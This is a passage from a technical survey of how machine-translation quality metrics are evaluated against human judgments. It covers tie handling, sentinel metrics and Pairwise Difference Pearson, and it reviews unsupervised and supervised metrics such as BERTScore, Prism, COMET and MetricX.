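At the segment level, WMT relied for many years on Kendall's tau. It looks at pairs of translations of the same source and counts those that the metric and the humans order the same way (*C*, for concordant) and those they order differently (*D*, for discordant). Without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Kendall's tau is pairwise accuracy on a scale from −1 to 1. But ties are common at the segment level, and WMT used four versions of tau between 2010 and 2022 that treat them differently. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) reports that experts gave both translations the same MQM score in 53% of the English–German pairs from WMT 2022, mostly because neither had any errors. COMET-22 tied only 1.3% of pairs, while GEMBA-GPT-4, which prompts GPT-4 for a score, tied 70%.

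"Ties Matter" uses six translations to show how ignoring ties can favor the worse metric. Humans give the translations penalties of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which agrees with the humans on 14 of the 15 pairs. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which agrees on only nine because it ranks the four translations that humans scored equally. The version of Kendall's tau that WMT used from 2017 to 2020 ignores pairs that humans tie, so it gives the second metric a perfect 1.0 and the first only 0.78.

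Deutsch and colleagues proposed counting correct ties as successes:

$$\text{acc} = \frac{C + T_{hm}}{C + D + T_h + T_m + T_{hm}}$$

*T* is the number of pairs with equal scores from the humans only (*h*), the metric only (*m*) or both (*hm*). A metric whose scores have many decimal places would almost never earn credit for a tie. Tie calibration corrects for this by treating any two metric scores closer than a threshold as equal. A program tries different thresholds and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy. The accuracy at that threshold is called tie-calibrated accuracy.

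The next table shows how four metrics ranked on the English–German data under three measures, among 18 entries.

| Metric | Tau, 2021–22 version | Tau, 2017–20 version | Tie-calibrated accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metric-X | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| COMET-22 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| MaTESe | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| GEMBA-GPT-4 | 1 | 15 | 6 |

The 2017–20 version of tau counts every tie by the metric as a mistake. MaTESe marks errors and often gives equal scores, and breaking its ties at random could have raised its result from −0.46 to about 0.15. The 2021–22 version can reward ties instead. If a metric gives every translation of a segment the same score, tau is undefined and the segment is left out of the average. MaTESe scored 0.281 on 773 segments, while Metric-X scored 0.270 on 1,133 segments and 0.296 on MaTESe's 773. A team could have exploited this by rounding its metric's scores so coarsely that difficult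 segments dropped out.

Tie-calibrated accuracy has neither flaw, but its values are hard to interpret. A metric that gives every translation the same score reaches 0.534 on these data because so many pairs are ties, while the best metric reaches 0.605. The threshold also comes from the test data and may not suit other data. BLEURT-20's best threshold for Chinese–English in 2021 did not work well in 2022, when 41% of pairs were ties, up from 23%. Deutsch and colleagues still consider the comparison fair because every metric gets its own best threshold.

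### Sentinel metrics and the danger of pooling

Researchers could also pool all *N* × *M* translations and compute one Pearson correlation. The result would then also depend on comparisons between translations of different texts. Some texts are hard to translate, so all their translations tend to get low human scores. A metric that only detected hard texts would therefore correlate with the human scores, even if it couldn't identify the better of two translations of the same text.

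*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) proves that the Pearson correlation between metric and human scores equals the Pearson correlation between the differences in those scores, taken over all pairs of translations. Taking differences doubles the covariance and both variances, so the correlation doesn't change. In a pooled correlation over 20 systems and 1,000 segments, only about one pair in a thousand has the same source, so the result depends mostly on comparisons between translations of different segments.

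In 2024 Perrella and other researchers devised sentinel metrics to expose this kind of fault. These are supervised metrics that are each given only the source, only the reference or only the translation. If a sentinel ranks high, a metric can do well on the test without comparing the translation with its source. Dilanni and Deutsch applied four measures to the English–German data from WMT 2024, and the table shows how some of the 26 metrics ranked. The last column is their own measure, Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP).

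| Metric | Pooled Pearson | Pearson per segment, averaged | Tie-calibrated accuracy | PDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XCOMET | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| COMET-22 | 9 | 4 | 11 | 7 |
| Sentinel, translation only | 10 | 11 | 6 | 16 |
| Sentinel, source only | 13 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| BLEU | 22 | 22 | 23 | 23 |

The source-only sentinel gives every translation of a text the same score. Pooled Pearson correlation still ranks it above BLEU, chrF and BERTScore. The other three measures of agreement with human judgments, which only compare translations of the same text, rank it last.

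The translation-only sentinel is harder to interpret. It can't check the meaning, but it can detect awkward grammar and odd wording, which are real errors, so it should get some credit. Sixth place still seems too high, because it puts the sentinel ahead of COMET-22, which also uses the source and the reference.

PDP takes the differences between translations of the same text, then computes one Pearson correlation over the differences from all texts. For systems *i* and *j* and segment *k*,

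$$\text{PDP} = \frac{\sum_{k}\sum_{i,j}(x_{ik}-x_{jk})(y_{ik}-y_{jk})}{\sqrt{\sum_{k}\sum_{i,j}(x_{ik}-x_{jk})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{k}\sum_{i,j}(y_{ik}-y_{jk})^2}}$$

If every system translated every segment, PDP is the same as subtracting each segment's average from its scores and then pooling them. When Pearson is instead computed separately for each segment, a trivial error in one translation becomes an extreme outlier if all other translations of that sentence are perfect, and it counts as much as a serious mistranslation elsewhere. PDP avoids this problem by keeping small score differences small.

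Tie-calibrated accuracy does not account for the size of differences. To show this, Dilanni and Deutsch built artificial metrics that each detect one type of error perfectly and nothing else. The human annotators had marked 1,884 punctuation errors, worth 0.14 points each on average. A perfect punctuation detector had a tie-calibrated accuracy of 0.526, well above COMET-22's 0.482, but a PDP of only 0.04. The annotators had also marked 39 passages as too garbled to count as translations, worth 25 points each. A perfect detector for these had an accuracy of 0.431, barely above the 0.429 from giving every translation the same score, but a PDP of 0.46. PDP is therefore the better measure of whether a metric detects serious errors.

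PDP also did well when human ratings were scored as if they were metrics. On the 2023 English–German data, it ranked two further rounds of human ratings first and second, while tie-calibrated accuracy ranked them fifth and eighth. This supports PDP only if one round of ratings is more reliable than the best metrics. Because PDP is a Pearson correlation, a single extreme score can distort it. For English–Spanish in 2024, it ranked the translation-only sentinel higher (seventh) than tie-calibrated accuracy did (tenth). Dilanni and Deutsch trust that result less because many of those translations had perfect scores.

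According to *Hy-MT3*, the official result at WMT26 was the average of SPA at the system level and a "screen-based" PDP at the segment level. Screen-based PDP presumably compares only translations that annotators saw together on one screen. SPA and PDP can rank the same metrics differently. COMET-22 was slightly ahead of chrF on PDP (0.610 against 0.601), but chrF was ahead on SPA (0.890 against 0.862).

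### How large a difference in score has to be

All these measures test whether a metric is good in general, but a developer whose new system scores one BLEU point higher wants to know whether people would also prefer that system.

In 2024, WMT's organisers tested whether the experts' MQM scores differed significantly for each pair of systems. They then fitted a curve to estimate the probability of a significant MQM difference for any given difference in metric score. The table shows the metric difference at which that probability reaches 80%. BLEU and chrF are on a scale from 0 to 100, while COMET-22 scores usually lie between 0 and 1.

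| Language pair | BLEU | chrF | COMET-22 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English–German | 5.4 | 3.0 | 0.018 |
| English–Spanish | 11 | 2.1 | 0.017 |
| Japanese–Chinese | 1.4 | 3.5 | 0.021 |

For English–German, the smallest improvement that people notice is estimated at more than 4 BLEU points, though many researchers had assumed 2 was enough. This threshold varies much less across languages for COMET-22 than for BLEU, which makes COMET-22's scores easier to interpret.

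A significance test on a metric's own scores doesn't show whether human scores would also differ reliably. For English–German, a difference of 0.97 BLEU or 0.0043 COMET-22 is usually enough to pass such a test. A 3-point BLEU improvement would therefore count as statistically significant in many papers, even though human scores might well show no reliable difference.

In a separate 2024 analysis, Kocmi and other researchers used a less strict criterion. They looked for the difference between two systems' metric scores at which the metric and the humans prefer the same system 80% of the time, whether or not the human preference is statistically significant. This difference was 2.34 for BLEU and 0.0056 for COMET-22.

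These thresholds are rough. WMT's organisers left out one system at a time and predicted the results for the pairs that included it. On English–Spanish, the share of correct predictions ranged from 0 to 100% for BLEU and from 60 to 100% for COMET-22, so the BLEU threshold of 11 is hardly usable there. A single reader also might not notice a difference that is statistically significant over hundreds of segments.

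A low threshold for gains in metric score accepts changes that people don't consider improvements. Raising it reduces these mistakes but rejects more changes that people do consider improvements. Mathur and colleagues found no good compromise for the metrics of 2019. A threshold strict enough to prevent false improvements required unrealistically large gains, and a more permissive one accepted too many false improvements. They concluded that metrics could not replace human evaluation in translation research.

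### Adequacy against fluency

MQM penalties cover errors of both adequacy (whether the translation preserves the meaning) and fluency. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) separated the two in five WMT test sets from 2023 and 2024. In 26% to 33% of system pairs, one system was better on adequacy and the other on fluency. The total MQM score ranked the more adequate system higher in 86% of these pairs, so a metric that mainly measures adequacy has an advantage in the official test.

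This happens because the systems differed more in adequacy than in fluency. The variance of their average penalties was 0.36 for adequacy and 0.12 for fluency. If all systems were equally fluent, fluency would add the same amount to every total and couldn't affect the ranking.

Part of the imbalance between adequacy and fluency comes from MQM itself, since experts tend to consider errors of meaning more serious. Shayegh and colleagues accept that part. The rest depends on which systems are in the test. To measure the rest, they divided the variation between systems by the variation within them, which cancels out the size of the penalties. This ratio averaged 38.5 for adequacy and 7.7 for fluency.

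To balance the test, researchers assembled artificial systems from existing translations. The first contained the most adequate translation of each segment, the second contained the second most adequate, and so on. They did the same for fluency. Balancing the test this way changed the ranking of the 13 metrics they compared. On pairwise accuracy, CometKiwi 22 XXL fell from first place to seventh, and a version of MetricX that they had trained rose from seventh to third.

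Dilanni and Deutsch favour the lean towards adequacy. They think a good test should rank metrics that focus on accuracy above those that focus on fluency, because a clumsy sentence often still conveys the meaning. They see PDP's low ranking of the translation-only sentinel as a strength, though someone who cares more about style could see it as a sign of bias. The right balance depends on the use, and is probably different for safety instructions than for novels.

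Shayegh himself later gave up the idea of removing the bias. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, argue that an imbalance is only wrong if it differs from the imbalance among all real translation systems, and nobody knows what that is. They also found that the artificial systems were unrealistic and distorted the test. Their new method keeps the real systems but gives them unequal weights, changing the weights as little as possible to reach a chosen balance:

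$$\beta = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{adequacy}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{adequacy}} + \sigma^2_{\text{fluency}}}$$

A β of 0.5 means that the weighted systems vary equally in adequacy and fluency. With equal weights, the variances that Shayegh and colleagues published give a β of 0.88 for Chinese–English in 2023 and 0.69 for English–German in 2024, so the official test favoured adequacy much more for Chinese–English.

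The balance between adequacy and fluency doesn't always affect how metrics rank. When Shayegh and Kazemi varied β, the ranking of several versions of MetricX and XCOMET hardly changed on the 2024 English–German data but changed repeatedly on the 2023 Chinese–English data. The method also can't produce every balance. In the Japanese–Chinese data, most pairs of systems differ in adequacy and fluency in similar proportions, so a very different balance would have to be based on only a few systems.

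Shayegh and Kazemi suggest that users write a few pairs of translations in which one is slightly more accurate and the other slightly more fluent, choose the one they prefer in each pair, and adjust β until metrics that score the preferred translations higher do better on the test. But even with β fixed, removing a few systems at random changed the ranking of metrics, and they have not found the main cause.

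## Unsupervised metrics for translation

The model behind an unsupervised metric learns from text without quality ratings. The text may be ordinary sentences, sentences paired with their translations, or paraphrases. Researchers may still use ratings to choose the metric's settings, so "unsupervised" describes only how the model learns.

These metrics either compare the model's internal representation of the output with that of the reference or use the model to calculate how probable the output is, given the reference or the source.

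### Comparing embeddings

The older word embeddings, which had failed on dialogue, give each word one fixed list of numbers, so "bank" gets the same numbers in a sentence about rivers as in one about money. The language model BERT produces contextual embeddings, which depend on the rest of the sentence. It learned by predicting hidden words in ordinary text from the words on both sides. BERT splits a sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its 12 or 24 layers computes a new embedding for every token.

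Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, built a metric on these embeddings. A program runs the reference and the output through the model separately. It then computes the cosine similarity between every output token and every reference token, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Next comes greedy matching, which pairs each token with its most similar token in the other sentence, even if another token already has the same partner. For reference tokens *x* and output tokens *y*,

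$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\cos(x_i, y_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\cos(x_i, y_j), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In the earlier example, the reference is "We don't speak Italian" and the fair translation is "None of us speaks Italian". The similarities below are invented for illustration, with the best match for each output word in bold.

| Output | We | don't | speak | Italian |
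| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.45 | **0.70** | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| of | **0.40** | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| us | **0.80** | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| speaks | 0.40 | 0.45 | **0.90** | 0.50 |
| Italian | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.50 | **0.95** |

Precision is the average of the five bold values, 0.75. Recall is the average of the highest value in each column (0.80, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.95), or 0.84. F1 is 0.79. The translation gets credit for "us" and "speaks", which BLEU did not count.

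The wrong translation, "I don't speak Spanish", could still score higher than the correct one, because "Spanish" and "Italian" occur in much the same contexts. Suppose the similarity is 0.85 for that pair, 0.85 for "I" and "We", and 0.95 for each of the two shared words. F1 is then 0.90.

On the German–English data from WMT 2018, BERTScore had a segment-level Kendall correlation of 0.550 with human ratings, compared with 0.415 for BLEU and 0.498 for RUSE, a supervised metric. It was also fast, scoring 2,998 sentences in 15.6 seconds on a graphics card, while BLEU took 5.4 seconds.

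Lo (2019), in *YiSi*, describes a closely related metric, YiSi-1, named after the Cantonese word for "meaning". It gives more weight to rare words, which often carry more of the content. If the reference document has *M* segments and *m* of them contain the word *u*, the weight is

$$w(u) = \log\Big(1 + \frac{M+1}{m+1}\Big)$$

In a document of 1,000 segments, a word that occurs in 900 gets a weight of 0.75, and a word that occurs in four gets 5.3. YiSi-1 uses these weights when it averages the similarities. It then combines precision and recall, with recall counting for 70%, so missing content lowers the score more than added content does.

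Weighting helps only if the model gives the mistaken word a low similarity. With weights of 5.3 for the language names and 0.75 for the other words, the score of "I don't speak Spanish" falls only from 0.90 to 0.87. Zhang and colleagues tried similar weights in BERTScore and found no consistent benefit for translation.

### Using probability as a score

A translation model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To use such a model as a metric, a program feeds it a finished translation and records the probability of each token in turn. The score is the average of their logarithms:

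$$H(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x)$$

Here *y* is the text to score, *x* is the text it should match, and *y* with the subscript "<*t*" stands for the tokens before position *t*. A perfectly predictable text scores 0, and less predictable texts score lower. Dividing by the length keeps long translations from scoring badly just because they have more tokens.

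Thompson and Post (2020), in *Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation in Many Languages via Zero-Shot Paraphrasing*, applied this idea in a metric called Prism. They trained one model to translate between 39 languages, then used it to "translate" from a language into itself, such as Czech to Czech, which it had never done in training. Such a model gives a high probability to a copy of its input, which suits a metric because an output identical to the reference should get the best score. An ordinary paraphrasing model lacks this preference because it learns to change the wording.

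In one of Thompson and Post's examples, the reference is "Hello world" and the output is "Hi world". Given the reference, the model assigns the output's two words probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6, so the score is (log 0.3 + log 0.6)/2, or −0.86. They noticed that the model penalised missing content less than added content. The full metric, Prism-ref, therefore averages the probability of the output given the reference and the probability of the reference given the output. A reference-free version, Prism-src, uses the probability of the output given the source.

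One worry is that a translation model can't judge systems that translate better than it does, since it may give a low probability to a good choice it would not have made itself. Thompson and Post could test this by comparing their two versions. Prism-ref agreed with human ratings significantly better than Prism-src in every WMT 2019 language pair except German–Czech, the only pair where their model translated better than the best competing system. For English–German, their model was 6.8 BLEU points behind the best system, yet Prism-ref beat the other metrics at the segment level. So a weaker model can judge stronger systems when it has a reference, but the worry seems justified when it doesn't.

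Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, scored text with BART, a model that learned to restore damaged text. Their formula allows a different weight for each token, but equal weights worked best, which makes the score a plain average of the tokens' log-probabilities. *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022) writes BARTScore the same way. The direction of scoring depends on the purpose. For summaries, the probability of the summary given its source document measures faithfulness. For translation, Yuan and colleagues averaged the score of the output given the reference and the score of the reference given the output, as Prism-ref does.

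On seven language pairs into English from WMT 2019, BARTScore had an average Kendall correlation of 0.281 with human ratings, below BERTScore (0.317) and Prism (0.326). Further training on news summaries and paraphrases, without human ratings, raised it to 0.331. Adding the phrase "such as" to the text raised it to 0.337, close to the supervised metric COMET (0.339). Most of that last gain came from German–English. The phrase adds nothing to a translation's meaning, so its effect suggests that BARTScore's probabilities also depend on wording unrelated to quality.

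### UvA-MT, a translation model that graded its own output

*Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* tested several indicators, produced by a translation system as a by-product of translating, for estimating the quality of that system's own translations. Later, at WMT25, a team from the University of Amsterdam used one model's likelihood to score the translations of every system in the test. Their metric, UvA-MT, was based on Google's open model Gemma 3 12B and scored each translation by the average likelihood of its tokens, without using reference translations.

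A translation model's raw probabilities are only weakly related to quality. In *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, Wu, Lei and Monz (2025) therefore trained models to increase the Pearson correlation between a translation's likelihood and its quality score, using about 2,000 examples per language direction. UvA-MT used this kind of calibration without any human annotations. But quality estimation models are often trained on human ratings, which may have influenced UvA-MT indirectly. Lavie and colleagues listed it as unsupervised with a question mark.

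The team entered the same model in the translation task, so the model graded its own output along with that of its competitors. Wu, Meng and colleagues (2025) report in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT25 General Translation Shared Task* that the system produced its translations with beam search, which looks for the most probable output. The metric therefore rewarded the system's translations for high probability, the same property the system had used to select them.

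UvA-MT ranked poorly. The table gives its average results on the 14 language pairs that have references, next to those of two sentinel metrics and CometKiwi, a supervised reference-free metric.

| Metric | SPA, system level | Tie-calibrated accuracy, segment level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CometKiwi 22 | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Sentinel, translation only | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Sentinel, source only | 0.509 | 0.193 |
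| UvA-MT | 0.466 | 0.464 |

At the system level it came last of all the metrics in this comparison, behind even the sentinel that never sees the translation.

Self-grading probably explains only a small part of this. Lavie and colleagues repeated the system-level test on a smaller group of translation systems, mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services. That group probably left out UvA-MT's own translations, but the metric's SPA fell further, to 0.374, the largest drop of any metric. The Prism results suggest another explanation. Many of the remaining systems were likely stronger translators than a 12-billion-parameter model, and UvA-MT had to judge them without a reference.

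UvA-MT did better at finding disastrous translations, meaning those that people scored below 10 out of 100. In English–Serbian, where some systems wrote in the wrong script, it identified such translations with an F1 of 69%, compared with 17% for chrF and 86% for a second human annotator. The model presumably assigns very low probability to Serbian text that isn't in Cyrillic.

### Hard cases

Zhang and colleagues looked for sentences on which BERTScore and people disagreed. They ranked 560 German–English outputs from WMT 2016 by similarity to the reference, with rank 1 being the most similar.

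| Reference | Output | Humans | BERTScore | BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| lack of knowledge of the German language | lack of knowledge of English | 558 | 131 | 313 |
| On Monday night | in the night of Tuesday | 413 | 135 | 55 |
| don't see Trump's temperament as a problem | see Trump's temperament is not a problem | 290 | 34 | 134 |
| about 5ft 11in tall | about 1,80 metres in size | 124 | 551 | 528 |

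In the first two rows, one wrong name ruins the meaning, but the names of languages have similar embeddings, and so do the names of weekdays. A wrong number should cause the same problem. The last row has the opposite problem, because the converted height is correct but BERTScore ranked the output near the bottom.

In the third row, a "not" has moved but the meaning largely survives, so the row isn't a real test of negation. If a translation dropped the "not" altogether, the formula suggests that precision would hardly change, because every remaining word would still have a good match. Recall would fall by about 0.025 for a 20-word reference if the best match for "not" had a similarity of 0.5. The real drop could be larger, because losing a "not" also changes the embeddings of the words around it.

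Word order is another difficulty. Zhang and colleagues tested metrics on sentence pairs in which swapped words often change the meaning, as in "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". They measured how often a metric scores a true paraphrase above a false one, where guessing gives 0.5. BERTScore reached 0.685 and BLEU 0.527. Contextual embeddings therefore capture only some of the effect of word order.

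Likelihood metrics can penalize a single wrong word much more heavily. Thompson and Post give these scores for the reference "Jason went to school at the University of Madrid."

| Output | Lowest token log-probability | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical to the reference | −0.26 | −0.13 |
| Jason attended the University of Madrid. | −2.01 | −0.57 |
| ... at the University of Berlin. | −10.34 | −1.06 |
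| Jason went school at University of Madrid. | −7.21 | −1.43 |

Prism's model ranks the good paraphrase above the sentence with the wrong city, while BLEU gives the wrong city 78 and the paraphrase 41. But Prism's model gives its lowest score to the clumsy sentence, which keeps the meaning. Harmless changes can also add up in a long segment. "Attended" lowers the score by about 1.9 more than a typical copied word does, and "Berlin" by about 10.2 more, so six rewordings like "attended" would outweigh one wrong city. Scoring in both directions should help catch a missing "not", because the "not" in the reference is improbable given an output without it.

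A fluent but unrelated sentence should score badly under either method if there is a reference. Zhang and colleagues used random sentence pairs to set the zero point of a rescaled BERTScore. Likelihood penalizes such sentences less reliably because each token's probability also depends on the tokens before it, so many words in a well-formed sentence are predictable whatever the source.

Ordinary test sets rarely expose this weakness because few systems produce fluent but irrelevant text. Thompson and Post scored translations with a language model that saw neither the source nor the reference, and its scores still agreed with human judgments better than sentence-level BLEU did in seven of ten language pairs that were either from English or between two other languages. At WMT25, Lavie and colleagues reported that automatic metrics still gave undue credit to fluent, irrelevant text in challenge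 sets, but did not single out unsupervised metrics.

### What metrics gain and lose without ratings

The main advantage of unsupervised metrics is that they do not depend on past raters or the systems those raters judged. Zhang and colleagues argue that metrics trained on ratings are expensive to build and may work poorly on new kinds of text. RUSE, a trained metric, had no version for translations out of English, whereas BERTScore needed only a suitable language model, and BERT covered 104 languages. In 2025, when the test texts were longer and harder and covered a wider range of languages, not relying on ratings may have helped YiSi-1 and BERTScore outrank, at the segment level, trained metrics that had recently done well.

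Developers also tune translation systems to supervised metrics more often than to unsupervised ones. When Lavie and colleagues removed the systems that might have been tuned this way, COMET-22's average SPA rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while YiSi-1's hardly changed (0.791 to 0.789). YiSi-1's score may have been stable because few developers tune systems to it. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that developers could use BERTScore as a training objective too.

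Unsupervised metrics still depend on the languages in their models' training text. Prism's model was not trained on Gujarati, and its correlation with human ratings for English–Gujarati was 0.313, compared with 0.558 for BERTScore. Human ratings also influence some of the metrics' settings. Zhang and colleagues used WMT 2016 ratings to choose which BERT layer to use, and Yuan and colleagues chose the phrase "such as" by testing different phrases on WMT 2018 data. A few such choices can build far fewer of the raters' habits into a metric than training a whole model on their scores can.

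These metrics include no direct evidence of which errors people consider serious. They measure closeness to a reference or probability under a model, and a translation with the wrong weekday can score well on both. Embedding metrics also depend heavily on the quality of the reference. Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs in which the human translation alone ranked first with pairs in which it ranked much lower. In the pairs with poor references, system-level agreement with human ratings was 0.163 lower for YiSi-1 and 0.148 lower for BERTScore, but only 0.043 lower for COMET-22, which also uses the source text and was trained on human ratings.

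## Supervised metrics for translation

A supervised metric learns from human ratings which errors matter. Most of these metrics are regression models. Such a model is a function *f* with adjustable parameters θ that takes a translation *h*, along with the source *s*, a reference *r* or both, and returns a score. Training changes the parameters step by step to reduce the average squared difference between the score and the human rating *y* over *n* rated translations:

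$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f_\theta(s_i, h_i, r_i) - y_i\big)^2$$

This average is the loss. Developers have changed almost everything else about these metrics in twenty years, but many still use it.

### Hand-made features

Alex Kulesza and Stuart Shieber published one of the first learned metrics for translation in 2004. Their program described each translation with a few numbers, called features, including its n-gram precisions, its length relative to the reference, and its word error rate, which counts the edits needed to turn it into the reference. They then trained a support vector machine on these features to separate human translations from machine translations. This kind of classifier looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two groups of examples. A new translation's score was its distance from the boundary.

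Training a classifier to distinguish human translations from machine translations required no quality ratings, because the researchers already knew which were which. But such a classifier learns what differs between the two, which isn't necessarily quality. Joshua Albrecht and Rebecca Hwa argued in 2007 for regression on human ratings instead.

BEER, which Miloš Stanojević and Khalil Sima'an introduced in 2014, learned from the rankings that WMT collected at the time. Its score is a weighted sum of features, written *w* · φ(*h*, *r*). The features cover matching character sequences, matching function words and content words, and word order. If people preferred translation *h*⁺ to *h*⁻, the weights should satisfy

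$$w \cdot \big(\varphi(h^+, r) - \varphi(h^-, r)\big) > 0$$

Each human preference between two translations gives BEER's linear classifier one training example, the difference between their feature vectors. After training, the same weights can score a single translation, even though the training data contained no human scores.

Like BLEU and chrF, these features record what matches but hardly anything about what the words mean. This limits the approach, because better weights can't recover the missing information.

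### From fixed vectors to fine-tuned models

RUSE (2018), by Hiroki Shimanaka, Tomoyuki Kajiwara and Mamoru Komachi, replaced the hand-made features with sentence embeddings. It used existing models, trained by other researchers for other purposes, to turn the translation and the reference into one vector each. RUSE combined the two vectors with their elementwise product and their absolute difference, and a small neural network mapped the result to a DA score. Only this network was trained on ratings. That was sensible when developers had a few thousand rated sentences, but it meant that the sentence vectors could not adapt to the task. If those models gave a translation with a wrong number nearly the same vector as the reference, the network had little information for detecting the error.

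BLEURT (2020), by Thibault Sellam, Dipanjan Das and Ankur Parikh, fine-tuned BERT, meaning that training also adjusted the language model's own parameters. BLEURT takes the reference and the translation as a single sequence, so each layer can compare their words directly. A linear layer predicts the rating from the final vector of a special first token, and the loss is the squared error.

A large model can overfit a small set of ratings, and WMT's ratings only cover the systems that took part. Sellam and colleagues therefore added a training stage between BERT's pre-training and the fine-tuning on ratings. They made 6.5 million altered versions of 1.8 million Wikipedia sentences by masking words and having BERT fill them in, translating sentences into another language and back, or deleting words at random. For each pair of original and altered sentences, the model learned to predict several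 automatic signals, such as BLEU, BERTScore and whether one sentence logically follows from the other.

None of BLEURT's pre-training signals is a human judgment, and one of them, BLEU, is poor even by the standards of automatic metrics. But they gave the model millions of examples of how sentences can differ before it was trained on human ratings. Pre-training helped most when Sellam and colleagues trained BLEURT on ratings of poor translations and tested it on better ones. Developers face this situation every year, since they have ratings for last year's systems and want to score this year's.

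### COMET, with and without a reference

COMET (2020), by Ricardo Rei and colleagues at the translation company Unbabel, also uses the source. It relies on XLM-RoBERTa, a language model trained on text in about 100 languages. The model encodes the source, the translation and the reference separately. A program then averages the token embeddings of each text, which gives three vectors *s*, *h* and *r*, and combines them into

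$$x = \big[\,h;\; r;\; h \odot s;\; h \odot r;\; |h - s|;\; |h - r|\,\big]$$

The semicolons join the parts end to end, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. A feed-forward network, a few layers of weighted sums with a nonlinear step between them, maps *x* to the score. Training adjusts the encoder and this network together to reduce the squared error.

Suppose *h* = (0.8, 0.1), *r* = (0.7, 0.2) and *s* = (0.6, 0.1). The products are *h* ⊙ *s* = (0.48, 0.01) and *h* ⊙ *r* = (0.56, 0.02), and the differences are |*h* − *s*| = (0.2, 0) and |*h* − *r*| = (0.1, 0.1). Together with *h* and *r*, these form a feature vector *x* of 12 numbers. In the large version of XLM-RoBERTa, each text has a vector of 1,024 numbers, so *x* has 6,144. A network could in principle learn the products and differences from the raw vectors, but it would need more ratings. Rei and colleagues left out the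 source vector itself because vectors from different languages line up imperfectly and they found that it added little.

Encoding the texts separately saves computation, because a program can reuse the source and reference vectors for every translation system. The disadvantage is that the final network compares only averages of whole texts.

COMET-22, the version that most papers still report, was trained on direct assessment (DA) ratings. Lavie and colleagues report that its training data came from the WMT rounds of 2017 to 2019 and from MLQE-PE, a corpus made for quality estimation.

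CometKiwi is the reference-free counterpart, trained on the same data. Lavie and colleagues compare its design to BLEURT's, with the source in place of the reference. It encodes the source and translation as one sequence using InfoXLM, a relative of XLM-RoBERTa with extra training on aligning languages. The original CometKiwi predicted both the quality of the sentence and which words were wrong. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, credit this joint prediction for its win in WMT's 2022 quality estimation task.

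*PEAR* (2026), which introduced a metric of the same name, points out that raters in several recent protocols see only the source and the translation. A reference-free metric therefore has the same information as the raters whose judgments it imitates, and a bad reference can't distort its scores. But it has to compare meaning across two languages, and a model trained on little text in one of them will do this badly.

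Larger models seem to be better at comparing systems. In the WMT 2024 results that *PEAR* reprints, CometKiwi, with 560 million parameters, has an SPA of 0.733, while the later CometKiwi-XXL, with 10.5 billion, has an SPA of 0.854. But their tie-calibrated accuracy on single segments is almost the same (0.547 and 0.552).

### Marking errors as well as scoring

xCOMET, which Nuno Guerreiro and colleagues published in 2024, predicts a score and also labels each token of the translation as correct or as part of a minor, major or critical error. The labels help a translator see what to fix, which a score alone doesn't show. The largest version uses a model with about 11 billion parameters, according to *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026). The input combines the translation with the source, the reference or both in one sequence. Training covers all three combinations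 so that one model can work with or without a reference.

The loss has two parts. One is the squared error of the score, and the other is the cross-entropy of the labels, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Training starts with DA scores alone, which are plentiful, and then moves to MQM annotations, which show where the errors are. The predicted labels also produce a second score, using weights much like those of MQM:

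$$\hat{y}_{\text{MQM}} = \max\Big(0,\; 1 - \frac{n_{\text{minor}} + 5\,n_{\text{major}} + 10\,n_{\text{critical}}}{25}\Big)$$

A translation with one minor and one major error gets 1 − 6/25, or 0.76. The final score is a weighted average of this value and the scores that the model predicts directly. The marked errors therefore only partly explain the final score, since the directly predicted scores can fall for reasons other than those errors.

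Fine-tuned models can also write the errors out as text. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, trained Google's open language model Gemma 3 27B to quote each error and give its severity and category. A program then searches the translation for the quoted words. The search fails when the words occur more than once, as with a comma or a short common word, which was the case for 21% of the errors that annotators marked in the 2024 English–German data. They therefore trained the model to include neighbouring words for these errors. The model was competitive with xCOMET at finding errors.

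### MetricX and the mixing of DA with MQM

Supervised metrics can be trained on DA ratings from WMT, which cover nearly 50 language pairs, or on MQM scores, which are more reliable but cover only seven. Google's MetricX uses both. For the versions up to 2024, Google first fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual model with 13 billion parameters, on DA scores. For MetricX-24, it then continued fine-tuning on a mixture of MQM and DA scores.

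MetricX-25 is built from Gemma 3 12B, a decoder language model in which each token's representation depends only on the tokens before it. Juraska and colleagues converted the model into an encoder, so that each representation can depend on the whole input. The metric averages the final token vectors, and a small output layer converts the average into a score, where lower is better.

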